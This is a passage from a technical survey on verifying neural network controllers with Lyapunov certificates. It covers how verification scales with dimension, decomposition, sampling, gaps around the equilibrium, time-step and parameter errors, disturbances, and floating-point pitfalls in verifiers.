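The output can reach m exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore solve every problem of this kind.

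The construction needs one input per variable, so its difficulty grows with the dimension. The problem is easier when the dimension is fixed, because a hidden layer of N ReLUs cuts an n-dimensional space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) pieces, and the network is linear on each one. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from N. With 40 neurons, the limit is 821 pieces in two dimensions, 4.6 million in six and 100 million in eight. The 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion on/off combinations, but almost none of them can occur in two dimensions.

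Deciding stability without a given V is harder still. In 2001, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every continuous piecewise affine system with three state variables, whether all trajectories converge to the equilibrium. A ReLU controller with a piecewise linear plant is a system of this kind. A proof for a particular system may still be possible. Gao and colleagues showed that, given V and a box, checking the decrease condition up to a small tolerance always terminates.

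Worst-case theorems are also a poor guide to how hard a trained controller is to verify, because training can favour controllers that are easy to verify. Shi and colleagues used the same architecture as Yang and colleagues for the planar quadrotor, but trained it using the verifier's bounds. Verification took 11.5 minutes instead of 1.1 hours, even though the certified region was 16 times as large. Training took another 107 minutes.

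### Verification times from two to twelve state variables

The table lists published verification times in order of state dimension. The times from Wei and colleagues cover only the decrease condition, which accounts for nearly all of the verification time on the larger systems.

| System | State variables | Source | Form of V | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yang and colleagues | Network | 33 s | Proof |
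| Path tracking | 2 | Yang and colleagues | Network | 39 s | Proof |
| Pendulum | 2 | Wei and colleagues | Network | 0.7 s | Proof |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | Yang and colleagues | Quadratic | 94 s | Proof |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Wei and colleagues | Network | 13 s | Proof |
| Cart with a pole, networks from Wu and colleagues | 4 | Yang and colleagues | Network | 129 s | Proof |
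| Cart with a pole | 4 | Li and colleagues | Network | 21 h | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Wei and colleagues | Network | 8.4 min | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Shi and colleagues | Quadratic | 11.5 min | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Yang and colleagues | Quadratic | 1.1 h | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Li and colleagues | Network | 58 h | Proof of invariance only |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | Quadratic | 8.9 h | Proof |
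| Robot arm | 8 | Wei and colleagues | Network | 9.5 h | Proof |
| Free-flying quadrotor | 12 | Li and colleagues | Network | – | Sampled trajectories |

The networks are small by modern machine-learning standards. Yang and colleagues use two to four layers of eight neurons for their controllers and at most 40 neurons for V. Wei and colleagues use one hidden layer of 128 neurons for V in these rows, and 32 hidden neurons for the controllers of the quadrotor and the arm. They ran the verifier on an Intel Core i9-13900K CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues don't name their hardware, so comparisons between sources are rough.

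The size of the box can matter as much as the dimension. Li and colleagues took about 5,800 times as long as Wei and colleagues on the cart-pole, but their box has a volume of over 30,000, compared with 8.9 for Wei and colleagues. For the planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues verified a box about 1,900 times as large as the one Wei and colleagues verified.

The fairest comparison is between the systems of Wei and colleagues, which were run on the same hardware and use a similar V. The time rises by a factor of 38 from four variables to six, and by a factor of 68 from six to eight. If each further pair of variables also multiplied the time by 68, a ten-variable system would take 27 days and a twelve-variable one about five years. These are rough extrapolations from three systems with different dynamics.

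### What the two eight-variable proofs cover

A controller that can't measure the whole state needs an observer, a second program that estimates the state. Counting the estimation errors as state variables doubles the dimension, from two to four for a pendulum and from four to eight for a quadrotor that has to hold its height using lidar. Yang and colleagues used a small neural network as part of the observer in both cases.

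The certified region in the lidar result fills less than 0.001% of its box, but volume is misleading in eight dimensions, because shrinking every side of the box to 23% of its length would reduce the volume by the same factor. CT-BaB later certified a larger region for this system, equal in volume to a box with sides 43% as long as the original's.

The robot arm is a SCARA, which has three rotating joints and one sliding joint. Its state is the position and speed of each joint. The proof allows for an unknown vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons on the tip of the arm. Because that force can keep pushing the arm away from its target, Wei and colleagues prove ultimate boundedness instead of convergence, meaning that every trajectory from the certified region enters a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stays there.

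The decrease condition leaves out a ball of radius 0.24 around the equilibrium. This ball fills only 0.0003% of the box, but along the shortest axis it reaches almost halfway to the edge. The set in which trajectories eventually remain can be larger than the ball.

The verifier can also report success without a strict proof. It reports success if its lower bound shows that V falls fast enough everywhere, or if it has found no violation and the gap between its upper and lower bounds is at most 10⁻⁶. In the second case, the condition may still be violated by up to 10⁻⁶. For the arm, V has to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the distance to the equilibrium, so at a distance of 0.5 it could rise at a rate of up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and still pass. The proof is strict only if the run ended in the first way, and removing the second stopping rule would settle whether it is.

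Long and colleagues say they haven't tried their multi-step condition on manipulators or humanoid robots. The SCARA arm is a manipulator, but its proof uses the classical decrease condition. Humanoids are much further from being verified. A humanoid with 25 joints has 62 state variables: a position and a speed for each joint, and 12 for the position, orientation and motion of the body. Cutting each axis just once gives 4.6 × 10¹⁸ boxes, which would take 146 years to check at a billion boxes per second. The impact of its feet on the ground can also make the closed loop discontinuous, which breaks an assumption of the usual convergence proof.

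### Making V and the controller easier to bound

A quadratic V is the simplest option. In six dimensions it has only 21 independent coefficients, and it adds no neurons to the graph. Yang and colleagues used one for both of their quadrotors and note that quadratic functions are often easier to train. But the certified region has to be an ellipsoid, or the part of one that lies inside the box. The decrease condition also still contains the controller network, so the verifier has to bound that network over every box.

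Wei and colleagues instead use Lipschitz networks, which constrain each layer, for example by rescaling it, so that the whole network can't stretch distances by more than a chosen factor γ. In principle, limiting γ doesn't rule out any Lyapunov function V, because V remains valid when scaled down.

The constraint also limits the network's second derivatives. For one type of layer, a tanh network with L layers has curvature of at most 0.77γ^(3/2)(L − 1). The verifier can then calculate the value and slope of V at the centre of a box and subtract an allowance for curvature. For γ = 1, one hidden layer and an eight-dimensional box with half-width 0.1, a bound that uses only γ subtracts 0.28 from the value at the centre. The improved bound subtracts the exact effect of the slope, plus 0.031 for curvature. With a half-width of 0.01, the first bound subtracts 0.028, and the curvature allowance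 in the second falls to 0.0003.

This reduces the worst-case number of boxes enormously, but it still grows exponentially. The next table applies Wei and colleagues' formulas to a cube with sides of length 1, a tolerance of 0.001, and limits of 1 on both slope and curvature.

| State variables | Boxes using slope limit only | Boxes using curvature limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
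| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Real runs finish much sooner because most boxes pass long before they become that small. On the planar quadrotor, the method took 1.9 hours on the CPU and 8.4 minutes on the GPU, while dReal had not finished after six hours. α,β-CROWN's times on the decrease condition are unknown for the harder systems because it returned invalid numbers or an error for every system except the pendulum.

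Halving γ for V reduced the arm's verification time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues caution that part of such gains comes from a less precise check, because scaling V down while keeping the tolerance at 10⁻⁶ makes the tolerance larger relative to V.

Certified training tightens the bounds without requiring Lipschitz networks, but it also has to cover the box with smaller boxes. Shi and colleagues expect splitting the state space to become less efficient in high dimensions and suggest splitting neurons instead, as verifiers for image classifiers do. An image has thousands of inputs, which makes splitting the input space impractical. However, those verifiers usually check small changes to one image, whereas a stability proof has to cover a large region, where many more neurons can switch on or off.

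### Dividing a system into coupled parts

If a large system consists of weakly connected parts, a verifier can check them almost separately. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, tested this on an artificial system with ten state variables arranged in five pairs. The first pair follows

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1x₉²,
dx₂/dt = −0.5x₁ − x₂.

Only the term −0.1x₉² connects this pair to the other eight variables. Let r₁ be the pair's distance from zero, √(x₁² + x₂²). The two terms with 0.5 cancel when one calculates how r₁ changes, which leaves

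dr₁/dt ≤ −r₁ + 0.1x₉².

The other pairs satisfy the same kind of inequality, except for one that has no outside term. If the largest of the five distances is r, the outside term adds at most 0.1r² to that distance's rate of change, while the pair's own dynamics subtract r. The largest distance therefore shrinks whenever r is between 0 and 10, so every trajectory that starts with all five distances below 10 converges. The proof involves at most three variables at a time.

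Liu and colleagues ran dReal on the whole system and on two decompositions of it, into five pairs and into ten single variables. All runs used a quadratic V on a 2020 laptop without a dedicated graphics processor. The table gives times in seconds for three boxes. Where it gives two times, the first is for a run that certified a small region and the second is for a run that enlarged it.

| Range of each variable | Undivided | Five pairs | Ten single variables |
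|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| −4 to 4 | 4.30 | 0.12 | 4.45 + 1.54 |
| −10 to 10 | no answer after 43,200 | 2.07 | 4.57 + 23.40 |

On the largest box, the undivided method ran for 12 hours without an answer, while both decomposed versions finished in under half a minute. Decomposition saved almost no time on the smallest box. The dimension is ten in every row, so the undivided method's failure also depends on the size of the box.

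Decomposition also changes the shape of the certified region. On the smallest box, each method found the largest region of its shape that fits inside the box. Treating the problem as a whole gives a ten-dimensional ball, which fills 0.25% of the box. Splitting it into five pairs of variables gives a product of five discs, which fills 30%, and splitting it into single variables gives the whole box.

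On the largest box, both decompositions certified a radius of about 5. For ten single variables, a cube can't do better. If every variable can range from −r to r, then at x₁ = −r the rate of change of x₁ can be as low as r − 0.5r − 0.1r². This is negative when r exceeds 5, so a trajectory can leave the cube. For the five pairs, the calculation above allows any radius below 10. LyZNet stops at 5 because its check bounds the slope of the coupling term instead of its value. The slope of 0.1x² is 0.2x, twice what the proof needs. Doubling the radius would multiply the region's volume by 1,024.

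The method needs each part to be stable by itself and the links between parts to be weak. For two parts with distances r₁ and r₂, suppose that

dr₁/dt ≤ −ar₁ + br₂ and dr₂/dt ≤ −cr₂ + dr₁,

where all four constants are positive. Both distances go to zero if bd < ac, meaning that the influence around the loop is weaker than the damping. A power grid or a line of vehicles may satisfy such a condition if each unit has its own controller and reacts mainly to its neighbours.

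A cart with a pole does not divide in this way, because the same force moves both the cart and the pole, and the pole falls over without it. A neural controller that reads every state variable makes decomposition harder, because it connects each part to all the others. The ten-variable test had no neural controller. The user also has to choose the parts. Liu and colleagues certified regions for this system with neural Lyapunov functions, but those regions were worse than the ones from the quadratic Lyapunov function.

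### Searching for a formula instead of a network

A network can also write V as a short formula. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to propose such formulas. A numerical optimiser looks for states where a proposal fails, and dReal checks the final candidate. Two tools that train neural Lyapunov functions, FOSSIL 2.0 and ANLC, found none for the six- and eight-variable test systems within five hours, while the transformer succeeded in 80% of runs.

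For a polynomial system with ten state variables, finding the formula took almost 18 hours, and only three of five runs succeeded. The final check in dReal took two milliseconds. The formula was the sum of the squares of the ten variables, which an engineer would probably have tried first.

The form of the equations can matter more than the number of state variables. A model of two connected generators has only four state variables, but its final check took 621 seconds because the formula and the dynamics contain sines that do not simplify. The ten-variable check was over 300,000 times faster.

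None of these tests includes a neural controller. If one did, the verifier would still have to bound the controller network, even if V had a simple formula.

### Sampling in high dimensions

Sampling avoids dividing the state space into boxes. Zanotta and colleagues used it to certify a system with 500 state variables statistically, far more variables than any system in the tables above has. In their comparison, methods that combine neural networks with satisfiability solvers failed beyond two variables. Sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares, reached its limit at 20 variables.

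However, the 500-variable system is linear. Its stability depends only on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds at that size. The test shows that the sampling method can run at this scale, but a linear system has none of the isolated regions of failure that make neural controllers hard to verify.

Such pockets become harder to find as the dimension grows. Suppose the decrease condition fails on a patch one tenth as wide as the box in every direction. In two dimensions, the patch covers 1% of the box, so a million random samples would hit it about 10,000 times. In six dimensions, it covers a millionth of the box, and a million samples would all miss it 37% of the time. In twelve dimensions, the chance that any of them hits it is about one in a million. So even a very small statistical bound on the share of violating states can allow a patch wide enough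 to matter.

Gradient searches find such patches more easily but can still miss them. Li and colleagues rely on weaker evidence as the dimension rises. They give a proof for the cart with a pole but use gradient searches for the six-variable systems. Their proof of invariance for the planar quadrotor took 58 hours and only had to cover a very thin layer at the boundary of a sublevel set.

In simulations of the free-flying quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, more than a million trajectories started in the proposed region, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent random draws, the rule of three puts the share that fail at no more than about 0.0003%, with 95% confidence. But longer gradient searches often still found states where V did not decrease. The controller may well stabilise the whole region, but in those cases V is not a valid Lyapunov function for that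 region, and no verifier could prove the decrease condition unless V were changed or those states were excluded.

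## What does a certificate leave unproved about the real system?

A proof covers a mathematical model of the machine, usually excludes a small region around the equilibrium, and relies on the verifier's arithmetic. A certificate can therefore pass verification and still not hold on the real machine. Most of these gaps have known fixes, but the fixes add conditions to check or variables to split.

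### The hole around the equilibrium

Many verification runs skip a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium because the drop in V shrinks to zero there. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a gap in earlier solver-based proofs. Wei and colleagues skip a ball of radius 0.3 for their pendulum and 0.2 for a path-following vehicle.

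A controller can fail to drive the state to zero inside the region around the origin that the verifier skips. In the scalar example, suppose each of the two neurons has a bias of −0.04, so that u = ReLU(−x − 0.04) − ReLU(x − 0.04). With V(x) = x², V still falls wherever 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.6, so a verifier that skips |x| < 0.1 succeeds. But u is zero when |x| < 0.04, and there the plant multiplies the state by at least 1.5 at each step. Every trajectory that starts with 0 < |x| ≤ 0.6 settles at about 0.081 or −0.081 instead of converging to zero.

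Wu and colleagues worked out what such a proof guarantees. If V falls by at least ζ > 0 at every step outside a cube of half-width ε, the trajectory enters the cube within V(x₀)/ζ steps, rounded up. It may leave again, but the plant, the controller and V can change only at limited rates, so V stays below cε from then on, where c depends on those rates. The trajectory also keeps returning to the cube.

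This theorem applies only if cε is below ρ, and c can be large. In the example, c is about 4.3 and ε = 0.1, so cε is about 0.43, which exceeds ρ = 0.36, and the theorem does not apply. Bounding the next state directly works better here because every state with |x| ≤ 0.1 moves to one with |x| ≤ 0.091, so trajectories that enter the hole never leave it. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but needs a new proof, which in this example correctly fails once ε drops below 0.081.

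For simplicity, Wu and colleagues still call the resulting set a region of attraction, so readers have to look for the caveat. Long and colleagues write their formally verified multi-step condition for every state in the box, but they don't explain how the verifier handled the equilibrium, where both sides of the inequality are zero.

### Closing the hole

Near the equilibrium, a smooth closed loop behaves almost like a linear system, and checking a linear system takes only an eigenvalue calculation. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use this to join two proofs for continuous-time systems:

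1. dReal proves that the neural V falls everywhere in the domain except in a ball of radius σ.
2. The program linearises the closed loop at the equilibrium and rejects the controller if the linear part is unstable.
3. It finds a quadratic function xᵀPx that falls along the linear part. A bound on the curvature of the closed loop then gives a radius r within which this function also falls for the full system.
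4. It checks that σ < r√(λ_min/λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P.

The last check ensures that the two proofs overlap. The sublevel sets of xᵀPx are ellipsoids, and one of them has to contain the excluded ball while staying within radius r. If P has eigenvalues 0.25 and 1 and r is 0.1, the excluded ball must have a radius below 0.05. A trajectory that enters the ball is then inside an ellipsoid it cannot leave, and converges.

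The same test in discrete time would reject the controller with the dead zone, because its closed loop has a slope of 1.5 at zero.

As described, step 3 is not fully rigorous, because Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature by taking its largest value over densely sampled states, and the true maximum may lie between samples. Interval arithmetic over the small ball would give a valid bound. The method also needs a twice-differentiable controller. A ReLU network qualifies near the equilibrium if none of its neurons switches exactly there, because the network is then linear plus a constant in a small enough ball.

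Linearisation is inconclusive for a system such as dx/dt = −x³, which converges to zero although its linear part is zero. Liu covers many systems of this kind by dividing the rate of decrease by a suitable power of the distance to the equilibrium, so that the margin no longer vanishes there. In the original scalar example, the drop in V is x²[1 − (0.5 + x²)²]. The factor x² goes to zero at the origin, but the bracket is at least 0.708 for |x| ≤ 0.2, so a verifier that bounds only the bracket does not have to exclude a region around the origin.

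### The time step

Long and colleagues turn their continuous-time plants into discrete ones with explicit Euler steps of 0.05 seconds. Each step adds 0.05 times the current rate of change to the state, which assumes that the rate stays constant during the step. But the motor on their pendulum can accelerate it at 160 radians per second squared, so one step at full torque changes the angular velocity by 8 radians per second, a third of its range in the box. A real pendulum would also turn an extra 0.2 radians (11 degrees) during that step, which the Euler model leaves out.

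Errors of this kind can make an unstable machine look stable. Take dx/dt = 4x + u with u = −42x, and let the controller update u every 0.05 seconds and hold it in between. The Euler model gives

x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.05(4 − 42)x_k = −0.9x_k,

so V(x) = x² falls by 19% at every step and a verifier would certify any interval around zero. Solving the equation exactly over one step gives x_{k+1} ≈ −1.103x_k, so the real state grows by 10% per step. A continuous-time proof goes wrong too. If u could change continuously, the closed loop would be dx/dt = −38x, which is stable.

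One can fix this by verifying a model that encloses the exact motion over each step, as reachability tools for continuous-time plants do, or by treating the discretisation error as an unknown disturbance. With the second method, the proof correctly fails in this example, because the error can reach 0.204|x| and 0.9 + 0.204 exceeds 1.

If the discrete model is exact, convergence at the sampling times implies convergence in between, because near the equilibrium the state can move only a little during one step. But a discrete-time proof doesn't show that the pendulum avoids obstacles between samples. At 12 radians per second, the edge of the box, it turns 0.6 radians from one sample to the next.

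Computing the input also takes time. If the input in the scalar example arrives one step late, the linear part becomes x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − x_{k−1}, which oscillates without dying out. A verifier can account for a delay by adding earlier values as state variables, which makes the boxes higher-dimensional.

### Wrong parameters

In the scalar example, suppose the plant's true coefficient is c instead of 1.5. The certificate for |x| ≤ 0.6 remains valid up to c = 1.64, an error of 9%. At c = 1.7, an error of 13%, a trajectory starting from 0.58 diverges. A certificate with some slack therefore tolerates small errors, but how large they can be is unknown without checking.

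The verifier can account for uncertain parameters by treating each one as another variable. Wei and colleagues describe a shortcut for continuous time. If the plant depends linearly on the parameters and their possible values form a box, the verifier only has to check the corners of the box. In discrete time the parameters appear inside V, so the shortcut works only if V is convex. A neural V usually isn't, so an uncertain mass and an uncertain friction coefficient would turn a two-variable pendulum problem into a four-variable one.

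Hu and colleagues estimate the plant from data, assuming it is a combination of functions from a known list, such as x, x³ and u, with unknown coefficients. Noise-free and sufficiently varied measurements determine the coefficients exactly. For noisy measurements, they derive conditions that hold for every model consistent with the data. But if the list is missing a term, such as friction, the model has the wrong form and the certificate may not hold for the real system.

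Wei and colleagues instead start from an approximate model with a proven limit on its error, and they treat that error as a disturbance. They caution that the certificate is only as strong as the limit. For example, if the limit holds with 95% confidence, the certificate also holds with 95% confidence.

### Disturbances and sensor error

A persistent disturbance usually prevents the system from converging to a single state. With an unknown push w_k, the scalar closed loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + x_k³ + w_k. The table shows how the region shrinks as the largest possible push grows.

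| Largest push | Safe starting distance | Final distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.05 | below 0.650 | at most 0.103 |
| 0.10 | below 0.569 | at most 0.222 |
| 0.14 | none | – |

The robust control Lyapunov functions of Wei and colleagues guarantee this kind of ultimate boundedness in continuous time. The decrease condition on V must hold everywhere in the region outside the excluded ball, even under the worst allowed disturbance.

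The pendulum has a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a motor limit of 15 newton-metres. The disturbance combines an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 newton-metres with friction. The certified region covers 72% to 75% of the box, depending on the number of layers in V, compared with 23% for a linear quadratic regulator and 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues. For the path-following vehicle, which has a disturbance of up to 0.1 radians per second in its turning rate, the certified region covers 62% to 64%, compared with 51% for the linear quadratic regulator and 44% for Chang and colleagues' method.

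These are large regions, but the disturbances are mild. The oscillating torque is about 1% of the largest gravitational torque on the pendulum. The guarantee about the final state is also loose. In simulations from 200 states on the region's boundary, the pendulum settled within 0.05 of the equilibrium in 9.65 seconds on average, but the proven neighbourhood has a radius of at least 0.3.

Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, cover the discrete-time case. They begin with a small certified region V ≤ c₁ and enlarge it to V ≤ c₂. For every state between the two levels and every allowed disturbance, the verifier checks that

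- V falls by at least a fixed amount;
- the current state is one the system is permitted to occupy;
- the next state stays in the verification domain.

In the scalar example with pushes of up to 0.05, one can enlarge the region from |x| ≤ 0.11 to |x| ≤ 0.6. The worst push moves x from 0.6 to 0.566 and from 0.11 to less than 0.107, so V falls at both ends and everywhere between them.

Serry and colleagues produce training data by simulating random disturbance sequences, which may miss the worst one. Missing it doesn't weaken the certificate, because the verifier checks all disturbances afterwards. Finding the small initial region is harder. They give methods for common types of equilibrium but describe the problem as open for general invariant sets.

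The multi-step models that Long and colleagues verified contain no disturbance. Adding one would take much more computation, because a new disturbance can arrive at every step. With one disturbance per step, a pendulum proof would have three variables to split at M = 1 and five at M = 3.

Sensor error has a similar effect. If the scalar controller receives x + e instead of x, the closed loop becomes 0.5x + x³ − e, so the table above applies with e as the push. Steep controllers amplify the error. If the controller's output can change 20 times as fast as its input, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the motor command by 0.2. Yang and colleagues include the estimation error in their proofs for controllers with an observer, but they treat the sensor readings as exact.

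### Convergence is not safety

A certificate with M > 1 allows trajectories to leave the certified region temporarily, and even a forward invariant region may contain dangerous states. The box that Long and colleagues use for their quadrotor extends 0.75 metres below the target position, so a certified trajectory could hit a floor 0.5 metres below the target.

The extra check is that every state in the certified region, and the M − 1 states that follow it, must be safe. Because the trajectory returns to the region within M steps, it then stays safe forever. Long and colleagues already test whether the next M states are in the box, so a user can run that test with the set of safe states in place of the box.

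In the two-state example, where the next state is (2x₂, 0.2x₁), suppose there are walls at x₁ = ±1.5. The largest disc that passes this test is the one found earlier for the square box, with an area of 1.77. But every state in the rectangle |x₁| < 1.5, |x₂| < 0.75, which has an area of 4.5, converges without touching a wall. Because of its shape, the disc leaves out more than half of this rectangle.

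In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to find the whole set of states from which the system converges to the equilibrium and stays safe. They define a function that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set and is infinite outside it. Summing this function along a trajectory, weighted by roughly the squared distance to the equilibrium, gives a finite total exactly when the trajectory converges and stays safe. A neural network learns this total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network's sublevel sets can then follow the boundary of the safe set, but they still need verification because the network is only an approximation.

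### Can the verifier be wrong?

The mathematics behind a verifier uses exact numbers, but the verifier's code usually works with rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to a billion gives a billion again, so a small term can disappear.

Researchers have exploited floating-point rounding to show that verifiers can report false proofs. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding hid part of the computation from a mixed-integer verifier. This let them insert a backdoor that the verifier missed. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated properties a complete verifier had reported as proved. Both teams deliberately searched for failures in image classifiers, so their results don't show how often rounding would invalidate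 an ordinary stability proof.

Stability proofs are most vulnerable to rounding error near the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues compute V as the network's output at x minus its output at zero. If those outputs are close to 1, 32-bit rounding can introduce errors of around 10⁻⁷. In the scalar example, the drop in V is smaller than this error when |x| is below about 0.0004.

Verifiers can avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, though this slows them down. Liu suggests this rounding for the bounds near the equilibrium, along with exact arithmetic on fractions.

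Alternatively, the verifier can output a proof that a simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the proof is a list of multipliers. In the mixed-integer example on [0.2, 0.6], the next state y satisfies y ≤ 1.02x − 0.096. To show that y is always below x, a checker assumes the opposite, x ≤ y, and adds both inequalities to 0.02 times x ≤ 0.6. The sum simplifies to 0 ≤ −0.084, which is false. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, which it can do exactly, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this type to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

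Proof checking doesn't catch a mistake in the statement being proved, such as the coding error that invalidated Wu and colleagues' certificate for the take-off drone.

The deployed network may also differ from the verified one, because engineers often round its weights to fit a small processor. They can verify the rounded network itself, or bound how much rounding changes the output and treat that change as a disturbance.

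### Small networks and ordinary reinforcement learning

The controllers that Long and colleagues formally verified have two to four layers of width 8, or at most about 250 parameters. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning are usually much larger. Long and colleagues trained one of their pendulum policies with the soft actor-critic algorithm. In Stable-Baselines3, a library they used, the default network for this algorithm has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 67,000 parameters for a pendulum. With a network of that size, the verifier would have to bound 7,680 controller neurons in sequence at M = 15, compared with at most 96 for the verified pendulum at M = 3.

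Such policies also often settle near the target instead of on it, which breaks the assumption that the target is an equilibrium. If the policy settles at a single nearby state, the user can find that state numerically and make it the new origin. If it keeps oscillating, the user has to prove convergence to a small set.

For now, a large policy of this kind can have a sampled certificate, like those of Long and colleagues, but a proof usually requires changing the controller. One way is to train a small network to imitate the policy and verify that network instead. The proof then applies only to the small network. Extending it to the original policy requires a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs, so that the verifier can treat this difference as a disturbance. Computing the bound requires only one copy of the large network and doesn't involve the plant or V, so it is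 much easier than verifying the large network over 15 steps.

The machine can also use both controllers. The large policy brings it close to the target, and a small verified controller takes over once the state enters the certified region. Only testing supports the behavior before the switch, but a proof covers everything after it. If the small controller's certificate uses M > 1, the state may briefly leave the region after the switch, and the machine must not switch back to the large policy when that happens.
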